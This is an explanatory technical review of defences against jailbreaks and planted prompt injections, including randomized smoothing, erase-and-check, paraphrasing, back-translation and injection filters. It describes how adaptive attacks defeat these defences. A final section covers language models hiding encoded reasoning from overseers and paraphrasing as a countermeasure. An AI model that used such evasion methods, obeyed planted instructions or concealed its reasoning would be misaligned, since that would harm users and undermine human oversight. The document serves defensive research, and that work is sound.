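2. In each copy, change a random fraction q of all the characters. The program can replace scattered characters, replace one continuous block or insert extra characters.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Let a judge, usually another program, label each response as harmful or harmless.
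5. Take a majority vote, counting a tie as harmless, and return a random response from the winning side.

If the changes break the suffix in most copies, the model refuses most of them and the attacker gets a refusal. Someone who asks an ordinary question gets one of N ordinary answers, which the model wrote in reply to a copy of the question full of typos.

Randomized smoothing comes from image recognition. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, added random noise to many copies of a picture and chose the label that the classifier gave most often. The noise was much larger than the attacker's change, so the change had little effect on the result. Their guarantee covers every change up to a certain size, and one of their classifiers was provably right on 49% of pictures in a standard test despite such changes. An attacker who writes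 a suffix doesn't have to keep the change small, so SmoothLLM needs an assumption about the suffix instead.

### The chance that the vote succeeds

Let α be the chance that one altered copy defeats the attack. The program alters each copy independently, so the chance that exactly t of the N copies defeat it is the same as the chance of t heads in N tosses of a biased coin:

Pr(t) = C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

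Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The defence succeeds if the attack fails on at least half of the copies, so its success probability is the sum of Pr(t) from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

With ten copies and α = 80%, the vote fails only if four or fewer copies defeat the attack, which happens 0.6% of the time. The table gives the defence's success probability for other values.

| Chance that one copy defeats the attack | 2 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies |
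|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 84% | 83% | 87% |
| 40% | 64% | 37% | 24% |
| 20% | 36% | 3% | 0.3% |

More copies strengthen the defence a lot when α is high but weaken it when α is below one half. Two copies do surprisingly well because a tie counts as harmless, so the attack has to work on both.

### When does a suffix fail?

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that each suffix is "k-unstable" for some k, meaning that the attack fails if at least k characters of the suffix have changed and works otherwise. Then α is the chance that at least k of the random changes land in the suffix.

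Suppose the prompt has m characters, s of them in the suffix, and the program changes M = qm characters. The chance that exactly i of the changes land in the suffix is

Pr(i) = C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

and α is the sum of these chances from i = k upwards. The full formula also allows for a random replacement that happens to match the original character. (The version in *SMOOTHLLM* has C(M, i) where C(s, i) belongs, apparently a slip, since the chances then don't add up to 1.)

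For a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character suffix and q = 10%, the program changes 24 characters, and on average 10 of them land in the suffix. If the breaking point is 6, α is about 98%. With ten copies, the chance that the vote goes wrong is then less than one in a million.

Real suffixes don't have such a sharp breaking point. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed different numbers of characters in GCG suffixes and fitted a curve to the results. For scattered replacements on Llama 2, the attack success rate after i changes was about

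0.292 × e^(−0.376 i) + 0.013

By this curve, the attack succeeds 31% of the time with no changes, 21% after one change and 4% after six. Contrary to the assumption, many suffixes fail well before the sixth change and a few survive long after it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest that a suffix depends on a few critical characters. If every change has the same chance of hitting one of them, each change cuts the share of surviving attacks by the same factor. The curve levels off at 1.3%, so some attacks survive no matter how many characters change.

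They replace the strict assumption with a looser one, that after at least k changes the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. This gives a lower bound:

α ≥ (1 − ε) × the chance that at least k changes land in the suffix

With k = 6 and ε = 5%, α is at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%. Ten copies would then fail about once in 48,000 attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies for a 95% guarantee, but by their formula two copies give 99.5%.

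Even the looser guarantee can be far too optimistic if suffixes differ in strength. The coin-toss formula needs a value of ε that holds for each suffix, but the fitted curve is an average over many. Suppose 95% of suffixes always break and the other 5% never do. The average survival rate is still 5%, yet one attack in twenty gets through no matter how many copies the defender makes. The curve's floor could mean that some suffixes never break. A defender can check by altering each suffix many times and recording how often it survives.

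### Results against suffixes and reworded requests

In a direct comparison, Robey and colleagues tested GCG and PAIR using ten copies with 5% of the characters changed in each. In PAIR, one model keeps rewording a harmful request until another complies. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, SmoothLLM | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
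| Vicuna | 58% | 1% | 82% | 47% |
| Llama 2 | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

SmoothLLM nearly eliminated the GCG attacks, cutting their average success rate to 0.75%. A perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability, cut it to 0.5% with much less computation. Smoothing did better against PAIR, whose prompts read like normal English, leaving an average success rate of 21% compared with 36% for the filter.

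Another result casts some doubt on how brittle the suffixes are. With two copies and 10% of the characters changed, GCG still succeeded on Vicuna 14% to 40% of the time, depending on the kind of change. The attack has to survive in both copies to succeed, so it must survive in a single copy at least as often, which doesn't fit the figure of less than 1%. The judge may partly explain the mismatch, because for GCG it counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, and the model often replied to heavily altered prompts by saying that the question made no sense.

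Robey and colleagues also searched for suffixes designed to beat a simplified version of SmoothLLM, but these did no better than ordinary ones. We can learn little from this test about an attacker who finds a way to search against the real defence.

### What ordinary users pay

SmoothLLM runs the model N times for each answer. The copies can run in parallel, so response time grows much less than total computation. Vicuna took about 3.6 seconds to respond with two copies and 4.2 with ten. Robey and colleagues consider this efficient because GCG needs about 90 minutes to find a suffix. But Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that one suffix can work for several requests and several models. The attacker can therefore reuse a suffix after finding it once, while the defender has to run the extra copies for every message, including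 the harmless ones.

The typos also make the model's answers worse. This table shows Llama 2's accuracy on two multiple-choice tests with 20 copies and scattered replacements.

| Characters changed | PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | OpenBookQA (elementary science) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 33.8% |
| 2% | 69.2% | 32.2% |
| 5% | 64.3% | 24.8% |

OpenBookQA questions have four options, so an accuracy of 24.8% is no better than guessing, although Robey and colleagues describe the scores with and without the defence as close. Replacing one continuous block of characters does less damage on PIQA, where accuracy was 70.3% with 5% of characters replaced.

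The paper also reports a variant that keeps normal accuracy by answering the original, unaltered prompt whenever the vote comes out harmless. As described, this would undo the defence, because the vote comes out harmless when the typos have broken the suffix, and the model would then receive the prompt with the suffix intact. The paper's tests still show strong protection, so the description probably leaves something out. The variant is worth testing before use.

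### How well newer models read damaged text

Models newer than Llama 2 and Vicuna often lose accuracy too when a prompt contains a few typos. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a single character in 10% of the words, imitating keyboard slips, and gave models four reasoning tests. The average accuracy of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, fell from 91% to 82% without its reasoning mode and from 91% to 76% with it. Each test had only 100 questions for this model, so the difference between the modes is less certain than the overall drop.

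SmoothLLM damages text much more than that. If a program changes 10% of all characters, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one error. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, solved 85% of school mathematics problems in clean text but only 19% when 30% of the words had one wrong character. A vote over several copies would recover some of the lost accuracy, but probably not most of it.

Other models can still read heavily perturbed text. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) put an invisible character after every character of the same kind of mathematics problem. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, while Qwen3-30B's fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. With three invisible characters after each visible one, DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 70.6% of the problems, but Qwen3-30B solved only 2.2%.

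What the noise destroys may explain why the two studies differ. Inserting characters leaves all the original ones in place, so a capable model can ignore the additions. Replacing a character deletes information, and in a sum such as 48 + 17, the context can't restore a lost digit. Zhu and colleagues found that scrambling a number turned a right answer into a wrong one 77% of the time, compared with 33% when the errors were elsewhere. This suggests that a defender should insert characters rather than replace them. But neither study tested adversarial suffixes, and a model that can ignore the noise might also recover some of the attack.

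Larger models can be less sensitive to typos, but size isn't the only factor. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that its severe typo test changed 16% of decisions for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6% for one with 9 billion. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models at sorting user requests by purpose. The most accurate on clean text, Qwen2-7B, lost nearly nine times as much accuracy from typos as its same-size successor, Qwen2.5-7B. A defender therefore has to measure the loss of accuracy on the model they use.

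### Repairs and rewrites

Several variants try to break the attack without leaving the model a damaged prompt. Self-denoised smoothing hides a random share of the tokens, asks the model to fill the gaps and then takes a vote over the repaired copies. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) also adds a repair step, and reports that its method also works against adaptive attacks. Repair is risky because a wrong guess can look normal. In one test by Zhu and colleagues, a program that corrected damaged words restored the original only 67% to 70% of the time, and the model's accuracy didn't reliably improve.

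Semantic smoothing rewrites the prompt instead of adding typos. It makes several copies by paraphrasing, summarizing or translating the prompt, or by smaller changes such as replacing words with synonyms, and then votes as before. A gibberish suffix rarely survives a summary. But nobody knows the probabilities of a model's rewrites, so the method has no guarantee.

A defender who runs the model can also add noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside it. This is closer to the original image method because embeddings, unlike letters, can change slightly. Customers of commercial models normally don't have the internal access this requires. A guarantee against small changes in the embeddings also wouldn't automatically cover a suffix, which adds whole new tokens.

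### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues designed erase-and-check, a defence whose guarantee doesn't depend on the suffix being brittle. It removes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

If an attacker has added a suffix of at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original harmful request. So if the filter catches the bare request, it also catches the request with any such suffix, including new ones. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on harmful requests without a suffix. This was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% on 120 test requests for a small classifier trained for the task.

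The cost depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. For a prompt of 40 tokens, the number of shortened versions to check is:

| What the attacker can add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| A suffix of up to 20 tokens | 20 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 610 |
| Up to 6 separate tokens, anywhere | about 4.6 million |

The number of shortened prompts to check grows in proportion to d for a suffix and to nd for a single block in a prompt of n tokens. For k blocks it grows as (nd)ᵏ, and for scattered tokens as nᵈ. Even with the small classifier, checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. A faster version that checked a random 30% of the shortened prompts caught more than 90% of the GCG suffixes, but it has no guarantee.

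Every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. "How do I kill a process in Linux?" is harmless, but erasing its last few words leaves "How do I kill". When checking for suffixes, the two filters still labelled at least 97% of harmless prompts correctly. The Llama 2 filter got worse more quickly when it had to check for blocks anywhere in the prompt.

Deleting tokens at random can give a guarantee too. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a classifier that receives only a random sample of the tokens in each copy. Suppose an attacker has altered 5 tokens out of 100. A sample of 10 tokens misses all five 58% of the time, while a sample of 50 misses them only 3% of the time. Smaller samples therefore give a stronger guarantee, but they also make it harder for the classifier to tell what the prompt is about.

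### Attacks that don't depend on exact characters

All these guarantees depend on the harmful part of the attack being in particular characters or tokens. A harmful request presented as a role-play or a hypothetical case has no such part. Changing a tenth of its letters leaves the story readable, and no deletion reveals a plainer request. No realistic number of changes reaches the breaking point in the coin-toss formula, so the guarantee does not apply and the model is as safe as it was without the defence.

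*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested this on six open models with 100 such prompts, or 200 for semantic smoothing. Four of the models refused every prompt without a defence. The table shows attack success rates for all six models together and for the two that did not refuse every prompt.

| Defence | Average of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
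| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.2% | 20% | 43% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |

No defence helped consistently. Self-denoised smoothing gave the clearest improvement on Granite, where it halved the attack success rate, but it did not help Phi-4 and may have made it more vulnerable. Pratap and colleagues explain that a model asked to fill gaps in a role-play prompt tends to restore the role-play, because the remaining text makes the missing words easy to guess.

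The rise on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, from 24% to 38%, fits the earlier finding that broken-up tokens can weaken a model's refusals, but it is weak evidence. Pratap and colleagues made 30 such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and some of the differences look like chance. For example, the success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check. A filter that only blocks prompts can't make a model more willing to comply, so that rise probably reflects variation between runs or a detail of the test.

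SmoothLLM did better against PAIR, cutting its success rate by roughly half on Vicuna and GPT-4. PAIR prompts also read like normal English, but they can still depend on particular phrases, according to earlier research cited by Kumarappan and Mehrotra. In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's own tests, PAIR's success fell more slowly than GCG's as they changed more characters, and it levelled off at a higher rate. A defender can apply the looser guarantee to such attacks, but only with a larger k or ε, either of which weakens it.

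## Does rewriting a prompt in other words stop jailbreaks and planted instructions?

Paraphrasing a prompt stops most attacks that depend on an exact string, but not attacks that work through their meaning, because the paraphrase still contains the harmful request or the command planted in an email. Whether paraphrasing stops a jailbreak (a prompt that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse) therefore depends on whether the main model refuses the plain version of the request.

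### From a suffix to a plain request

In a paraphrasing defence, the defender sends the user's prompt to a second model, asks it to restate the text, and passes only the restatement to the main model. Unlike SmoothLLM, which gives the main model a prompt full of typos, this gives it a clean one. The paraphraser tends to drop the gibberish of an adversarial suffix or turn it into ordinary words, which breaks the attack.

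Jain and colleagues tested paraphrasing in 2023 with the same 20-token suffixes they used to test re-tokenization. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, paraphrased the prompts for three small open chatbots. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Suffix, no defence | Suffix, paraphrased | Harmful request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
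| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

We can estimate from this how many suffixes survived. Let a be the success rate with the suffix, r the rate for the harmful request alone, and s the chance that the suffix still works after paraphrasing. If paraphrasing doesn't otherwise change how often the model refuses, then

success rate after paraphrasing = s × a + (1 − s) × r

This gives s ≈ 3% for Guanaco and zero for Vicuna. Paraphrasing disabled nearly every suffix on both models, but a third of the attempts on Guanaco still worked because Guanaco often complied with harmful requests even without a working suffix.

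Alpaca refused almost nothing, so removing the suffix made little difference. The attack's success rate fell below the rate for the request without a suffix, because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt and Alpaca then received the refusal instead. A paraphraser with its own safety training can therefore block some harmful requests itself.

Paraphrasing made the answers to harmless prompts worse, lowering AlpacaEval scores by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector has flagged. Their perplexity filter caught almost all the adversarial suffixes but also flagged nearly one in ten ordinary prompts. Blocking that many ordinary prompts would be unacceptable, but paraphrasing them would only make some answers slightly worse.

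Like semantic smoothing, this approach doesn't help against a jailbreak written as a role-play, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the story.

### Inferring the request from the answer

Back-translation, which researchers proposed as a defence in 2024, tries to get around this by working from the model's answer:

1. The main model answers the original prompt. If it refuses, the process ends there.
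2. A second model reads only the answer and guesses what request would have produced it.
3. The main model receives the guessed request.
4. If the model refuses the guess, the system withholds the original answer. Otherwise the user gets that answer unchanged.

The attacker writes the prompt but has less control over the answer, which a second model uses to guess the request. If a role-play prompt produces working instructions for a break-in, the guess is likely to be a plain request for those instructions, which the model may refuse. Ordinary users also lose less than with direct paraphrasing, because the model answers their exact words. They still wait for two more model calls, and a bad guess can block a harmless answer. For example, the second model might read a summary of a murder trial and infer a request for advice on poisoning someone.

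Back-translation still relies on the main model to refuse the plain request. It can also fail if the attacker gets the main model to disguise its answer, for example as a scene in a novel, because the second model may then infer a harmless request for fiction.

### Commands in emails and files

Unlike a jailbreak request, an instruction planted in a document may look harmless even in plain words. A request for help with a break-in should trigger the model's safety training, but a request to forward an email usually won't, since users make such requests every day. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a perfectly safe model could follow planted instructions because they look legitimate.

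A rewriter for documents therefore has to remove commands or turn them into descriptions. "Forward the invoice to this address" could become "The sender asks the reader to forward the invoice". This gives the model the same information without addressing it, but the model may still act on the description.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) reported that rewriting was a weak defence against planted instructions. The tests used command-line agents, with attacks and tasks on which the agents were especially vulnerable. Averaged over five models, the planted instructions succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence and 41.9% of the time when the incoming text was rewritten. On two of the models, rewriting slightly increased the success rate.

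Two defences that kept the original wording did better. Marking where each piece of outside text began and ended reduced the rate to 25.7%, and telling the agent not to follow instructions in such text reduced it to 14.3%. This warning also raised one model's task score by 42.4 points and lowered another's by 16.9.

A filter trained to remove planted instructions can do much better than a general paraphraser. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on documents with and without planted commands. The model takes the user's request as input along with the document, so that it can keep the instructions that belong to the task. They also considered deleting every imperative sentence, but harmless text contains imperatives too, such as an email that lists the week's tasks.

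DataFilter cut the average attack success rate from over 40% to 2.2% and reduced the usefulness of the protected models by about 1%. PromptArmor, which prompts a general model to find and remove planted instructions, let 5.9% of attacks succeed and reduced usefulness by 4.1%. Wang and colleagues didn't test attacks optimized by a search program, and they acknowledge that the most advanced of these can break all existing defences.

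### When the agent needs the instructions

The loss can be much larger when the agent has to follow something in the document to do its job. Users often leave out details and expect an agent to find them in a manual or an error message. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) built a test of this from 89 command-line tasks. They removed a necessary detail from each request and put it somewhere the agent would normally look, next to an unrelated instruction.

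In one task, the user wants to recover records from a damaged database. The added text explains the damage and gives the number of records, but also contains an instruction to save the version of the operating system kernel. A good agent uses the explanation and ignores the instruction.

Soft instruction de-escalation rewrites incoming text to remove instructions before the agent reads it. In a test with GPT-5.4 mini as the agent, it reduced the share of runs in which the agent carried out a planted instruction unrelated to its task from 65% to 3%. But the share of tasks completed fell from 36% to 1%, because the rewriter also removed details the agent needed.

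This loss is far larger than DataFilter's 1%, but the two tests measure different things. Mavali and colleagues note that earlier security tests rarely required agents to follow instructions they found in a document, so a filter could delete almost every instruction without hurting performance much. Users who give complete instructions can expect a smaller loss than users who write "follow the setup guide".

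Some models can tell a missing task detail from an unrelated instruction without a filter. Claude Opus 4.7, since succeeded by newer models, ignored 94% of the unrelated instructions it came across. When it read the missing detail, it completed 77% of the tasks it could do with full instructions. GPT-5.5 completed 85% on the same measure but ignored only 27% of the unrelated instructions.

A system can also rewrite only the text it suspects. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes a defence that waits until the agent proposes an action, then checks whether a piece of outside text seems to have caused it. If so, a model rewrites that text, using the user's request and a description of the tool the agent is trying to use. The rewriter would not have all of this context when the document first arrives.

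Waiting also means that the agent's chain of thought may already contain a justification for following the planted instruction. Cleaning the document doesn't remove that justification, so CausalArmor also hides the affected reasoning before the agent tries again.

### When the rewriter obeys the text

A paraphraser is usually a language model, so it can treat the text as a request instead of rewriting it. In tests by Jain and colleagues, ChatGPT sometimes answered a harmless question it was supposed to paraphrase. Vicuna then received the answer as the user's message and thanked the user for the information. The team suspects that such mix-ups caused part of the drop in AlpacaEval scores.

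An attacker can also write text designed to make the paraphraser output an attack string. Jain and colleagues used Llama 2 7B as the paraphraser and, with full access to the model, searched for and found an input that made it return a ten-token attack string exactly. They expected this to be harder when the attacker doesn't know which paraphraser the defender uses, but left that to future work.

To check whether the rewriter has been hijacked, soft instruction de-escalation inserts a dummy instruction into the document before rewriting it. If the dummy is still there afterwards, the rewriter has failed and the system can reject the text. Text that passes this check may still contain other instructions that the rewriter missed.

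*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution about such checks. It describes attacks on Data Sentinel, which asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the document, and treats failure to repeat the word as a sign of tampering. The attacks got past the check every time and still made the system perform the wrong task. Data Sentinel detects planted instructions rather than rewriting text, but both checks use one known item to judge whether a model has handled the rest of the text properly.

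Another option is a filter that can delete text but can't write any. *CommandSans* (2025) describes a classifier that labels which tokens in a tool's output belong to instructions for an AI system, then removes them. An attacker can still fool the classifier into missing a command or deleting something useful, but the classifier can't answer a question in the document or add a new command.

### Why a defence can look stronger than it is

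Image recognition researchers had already learned to distrust good results from defences that alter the input. Some of these defences passed a picture through a generative model to remove an attacker's changes, and Jain and colleagues modelled their paraphrasing defence on them. Others compressed the picture, cropped it at random or reduced the number of colours.

Attackers on image classifiers normally use the gradient, which measures how each small change to the picture would affect the result. Compression can make the gradient useless because rounding hides the effect of small changes. Random cropping makes it noisy because the same picture gives a different gradient each time. In both cases the attacker's search stalls and the defence scores well, even though pictures that fool the classifier may still exist.

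In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed how misleading a defence's test scores could be. They examined nine recent defences for image classifiers and found that seven, including one that used compression, cropping and similar transformations, relied on depriving attackers of a usable gradient. They recovered a usable gradient by replacing the steps that blocked it with smooth approximations and averaging over the random steps. Their attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly.

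A paraphraser also interferes with gradients, because it replaces the attacker's tokens and may choose different words each time. In 2023, Jain and colleagues thought this interference might protect language models better than it had protected image classifiers, because searching for effective text was slow and took a lot of computation. But an attacker doesn't need gradients, since a person or another model can write a prompt, see how the target responds and reword it.

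### Paraphrasing under adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ordinary and adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.0. Each attack planted text in material the model would retrieve, to try to make it leak the user's passport number through a calendar event. The defence used another model to paraphrase the planted text.

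The table shows how often the best text from each of three automated attacks succeeded. Beam Search produces strings of random-looking tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP produce ordinary language. For the middle column, the attacker prepared the text against an undefended model.

| Attack | No defence | Paraphrasing, ordinary attack | Paraphrasing, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |
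| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| TAP | 100% | 77.4% | 95.2% |

Paraphrasing worked best against the random-looking strings, as expected from how it works. It was much less effective against attacks written in ordinary language, even before the attackers adapted, and the adaptive version of TAP nearly cancelled its effect.

The other two attacks did worse when they adapted. Shi and colleagues suspect that, as with the image defences, the defended model gives the search poor feedback but is still vulnerable. A defender who tested only the adaptive version of Beam Search would find a success rate of 4.8%, although text prepared without knowledge of the defence succeeded 17.6% of the time. A fair test therefore needs adaptive and non-adaptive attacks and several search methods, and the defender should judge the defence by the worst result.

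In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues applied this standard to 12 published defences, attacking them with automated searches, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 participants. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For example, the success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, rose from 2% to 96%.

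These figures show that a low attack success rate against a fixed set of attacks can be weak evidence that a defence works. They don't measure how well paraphrasing works, because none of the 12 defences was a paraphraser. In one part of the study, the human participants together succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. There is no reason to expect a defence that only blocks gradients to stop people, because people don't use gradients.

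*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) re-tested paraphrasing and SmoothLLM against jailbreaks on Llama 3. Four older attacks succeeded 4% to 12% of the time against paraphrasing and 1% to 3% against SmoothLLM. The paper's new attack succeeded 98% of the time against paraphrasing and 99% against SmoothLLM. The older attacks were a weak test, since they worked only 15% to 42% of the time with no defence. The new attack assumes full access to the model, so the result may not carry over to commercial models that outsiders can only query.

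### How much the attacker has to pay

Defenders can reply that many attackers won't adapt to the defence. They copy a known jailbreak or send the same planted text to thousands of people, and a filter that stops unmodified attacks protects users from these attackers. Nasr and colleagues accept this argument for detectors, which they call a useful but limited part of a broader defence. Jain and colleagues argue that a defence has value if it greatly increases the computation an attacker needs, even if a determined attacker can eventually break it.

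There is only weak evidence that paraphrasing makes attacks expensive enough to deter attackers. Shi and colleagues report that a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. The adaptive TAP attack that beat paraphrasing needed 1,080 queries to the model. Paraphrasing adds a model call to each query, but even several times $10 would be cheap for an attacker who wants passport numbers. Shi and colleagues also tested each planted text on 500 different examples, so an attacker could pay for the search once and use the result on many people.

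Adding a warning to the prompt takes less computation than paraphrasing and can also block many attacks. In the same tests on Gemini 2.0, a warning after the retrieved text not to reveal private information held the success rates of all three adaptive attacks to 10.8% or less. Against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist planted instructions, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time without the warning and 6.2% with it. The warning can interfere when users want the model to share their data. It may also be less effective than these results suggest, because Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate against two other prompt-based defences from as low as 1% to above 95%.

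The lowest attack success rates in the Gemini tests came from a check on the model's response. A separate model received the user's request and the response, but not the retrieved text, and judged whether the response made sense for the request. No adaptive attack succeeded more than 3% of the time. Because the planted text never reached this model directly, the attacker couldn't give it instructions directly, as they can with a paraphraser. The check could still block legitimate work when a user asks an agent to follow a setup guide, because the right actions may look strange without the guide.

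## Does paraphrasing a model's reasoning remove messages hidden in it?

Paraphrasing removes most of the information hidden in the wording of a model's reasoning, at least in tests where researchers hid it. It removes much less of the information carried by the content. The threat differs from a jailbreak or a planted instruction because the model that wrote the text may have hidden the message itself.

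### How wording can carry reasoning

A language model can do only a limited number of sequential computing steps for each token it writes. To solve a problem that needs more, it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, which is much of the purpose of a chain of thought. This helps overseers, because a long plan has to pass through text they can check. Encoded reasoning would remove that advantage, because the model would record its intermediate results in seemingly arbitrary choices of phrasing and use them later without any reader having seen the steps.

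Ordinary training could encourage models to hide messages in their reasoning. Developers often reward correct answers and penalize reasoning they dislike, so a model that needs a penalized step would score best by hiding that step. In a small demonstration in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5 to give political opinions that matched the user's. The user's message only hinted at their politics, by alluding to a presidential election that the model had to identify. Models trained to answer immediately matched the user's views 54% of the time. Models trained to start with one of 18 bland sentences, chosen according to the election, matched them 80% of the time. Choosing the sentence at random gave no such gain, so the benefit came from the information in the choice.

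Although the researchers taught the models this code, two of the six training runs failed to produce a model that used it accurately. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) reports that nobody has yet observed a production model hiding its reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Tests of paraphrasing therefore rely on messages that researchers planted.

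### Where the rewriting happens

The proposed remedy is to have a second model, which the developer trusts, rewrite the reasoning. If only the overseer receives the paraphrase, the suspect model still has its original text and can use any code in it. To stop hidden reasoning, the developer has to replace the text that the model itself continues from:

1. The model writes a stretch of reasoning.
2. The paraphraser rewrites it.
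3. The model continues from the rewritten text, without access to the original.
4. The process repeats until the model gives its answer.

A model can still use a code within a single stretch of reasoning before the paraphraser rewrites that stretch. Shorter stretches leave less room for this but require more frequent rewriting.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) calls the goal paraphrase invariance, meaning that the model should behave and perform much the same when a paraphraser rewrites all its intermediate reasoning. If it does, the model probably didn't need anything the paraphraser removed. The paper also gives a reason to keep the original text. The paraphraser could drop something true and revealing that the model mentioned but that its reasoning didn't depend on.

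A model can write a plausible argument that has little to do with how it reached its answer, and a good paraphrase of that argument will be just as misleading. Roger and Greenblatt tested only whether paraphrasing removes hidden information.

### A test with random bits

Their test has four steps:

1. A program receives a question and a random string of bits, and produces an answer with the bits hidden in it.
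2. A paraphraser rewrites the answer.
3. Another program, which knows how the first one hid the bits, tries to recover them from the paraphrase.
4. A judge scores the quality of the answer before and after paraphrasing.

The hiding programs could call language models without limit and agree on a method in advance, which a model reasoning by itself probably couldn't do. If these programs get few bits through paraphrasing, a model should get even fewer through. This holds only if the researchers' methods are at least as good as any the model might discover, and Roger and Greenblatt concede that a future model might find better ones during long training.

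They also left out methods aimed at the weaknesses of a particular paraphraser, reasoning that a developer would train the paraphraser after the suspect model was finished and could correct such weaknesses. But they used an ordinary GPT-3.5 and left training a special paraphraser to later work. In most of the tests, GPT-3.5 rewrote answers written by GPT-4, and both models are now long out of date.

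To estimate the channel capacity, they counted how often the second program recovered the whole string. For a string of n bits that it recovers a fraction f of the time, the estimate is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

The two subtracted terms are the uncertainty that remains after decoding. The formula assumes that when decoding fails, all 2ⁿ − 1 wrong strings are equally likely. If a program recovers a 30-bit string 5% of the time, C is about 1.2 bits. If it does no better than guessing, f is 1/2ⁿ and C is zero.

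The formula counts a nearly correct string as completely lost, so it underestimates the capacity when part of the string often survives. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimates and concluded that the choice made little difference to their results.

### About two bits per answer

The test used 256 varied requests from AlpacaEval, which give a writer many free choices, and 254 multiple-choice mathematics questions from AQUA-RAT. The mathematics solutions should be easier to paraphrase, since a good solution often rests on a few insights that the paraphraser can keep.

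Before paraphrasing, some of the methods hid several bits in each answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, almost none got more than 2 bits per answer through, and only those that damaged the answers most got more than 1. Answers averaged between about 750 and 1,300 bytes, so 2 bits per answer is at most about 3 bits per kilobyte. For comparison, the average entropy of an answer from Llama 2, one of the models tested, was 521 bits for mathematics and 783 for AlpacaEval, which is roughly the most the model could hide without changing how it normally writes.

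Roger and Greenblatt conclude that a limit of 3 bits per kilobyte would make encoded reasoning mostly useless. This is convincing for long hidden calculations, since a single 30-bit number would take 10 kilobytes of text. It is less convincing when one small fact is enough to determine the outcome. In their demonstration, the choice among 18 opening sentences carried at most log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2 bits, which would take 1.4 kilobytes at that rate. A message this short would often arrive garbled, but a model that reasons at length has room to repeat it.

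### What the rewriting costs

On AlpacaEval, paraphrasing lowered the scores of answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 8%. On the mathematics questions, the loss was far smaller than the difference in quality between the two models.

The mathematics score measured how good the written solution looked to the judge, not whether the final answer was right, so it calls for some caution. In one published example, the original solution to a question about playing cards multiplied 1/52 by 1/4 and got 1/20, and the paraphrase corrected this to 1/208. A user might welcome the correction, but an overseer who read only the paraphrase wouldn't know that the first model had made a mistake.

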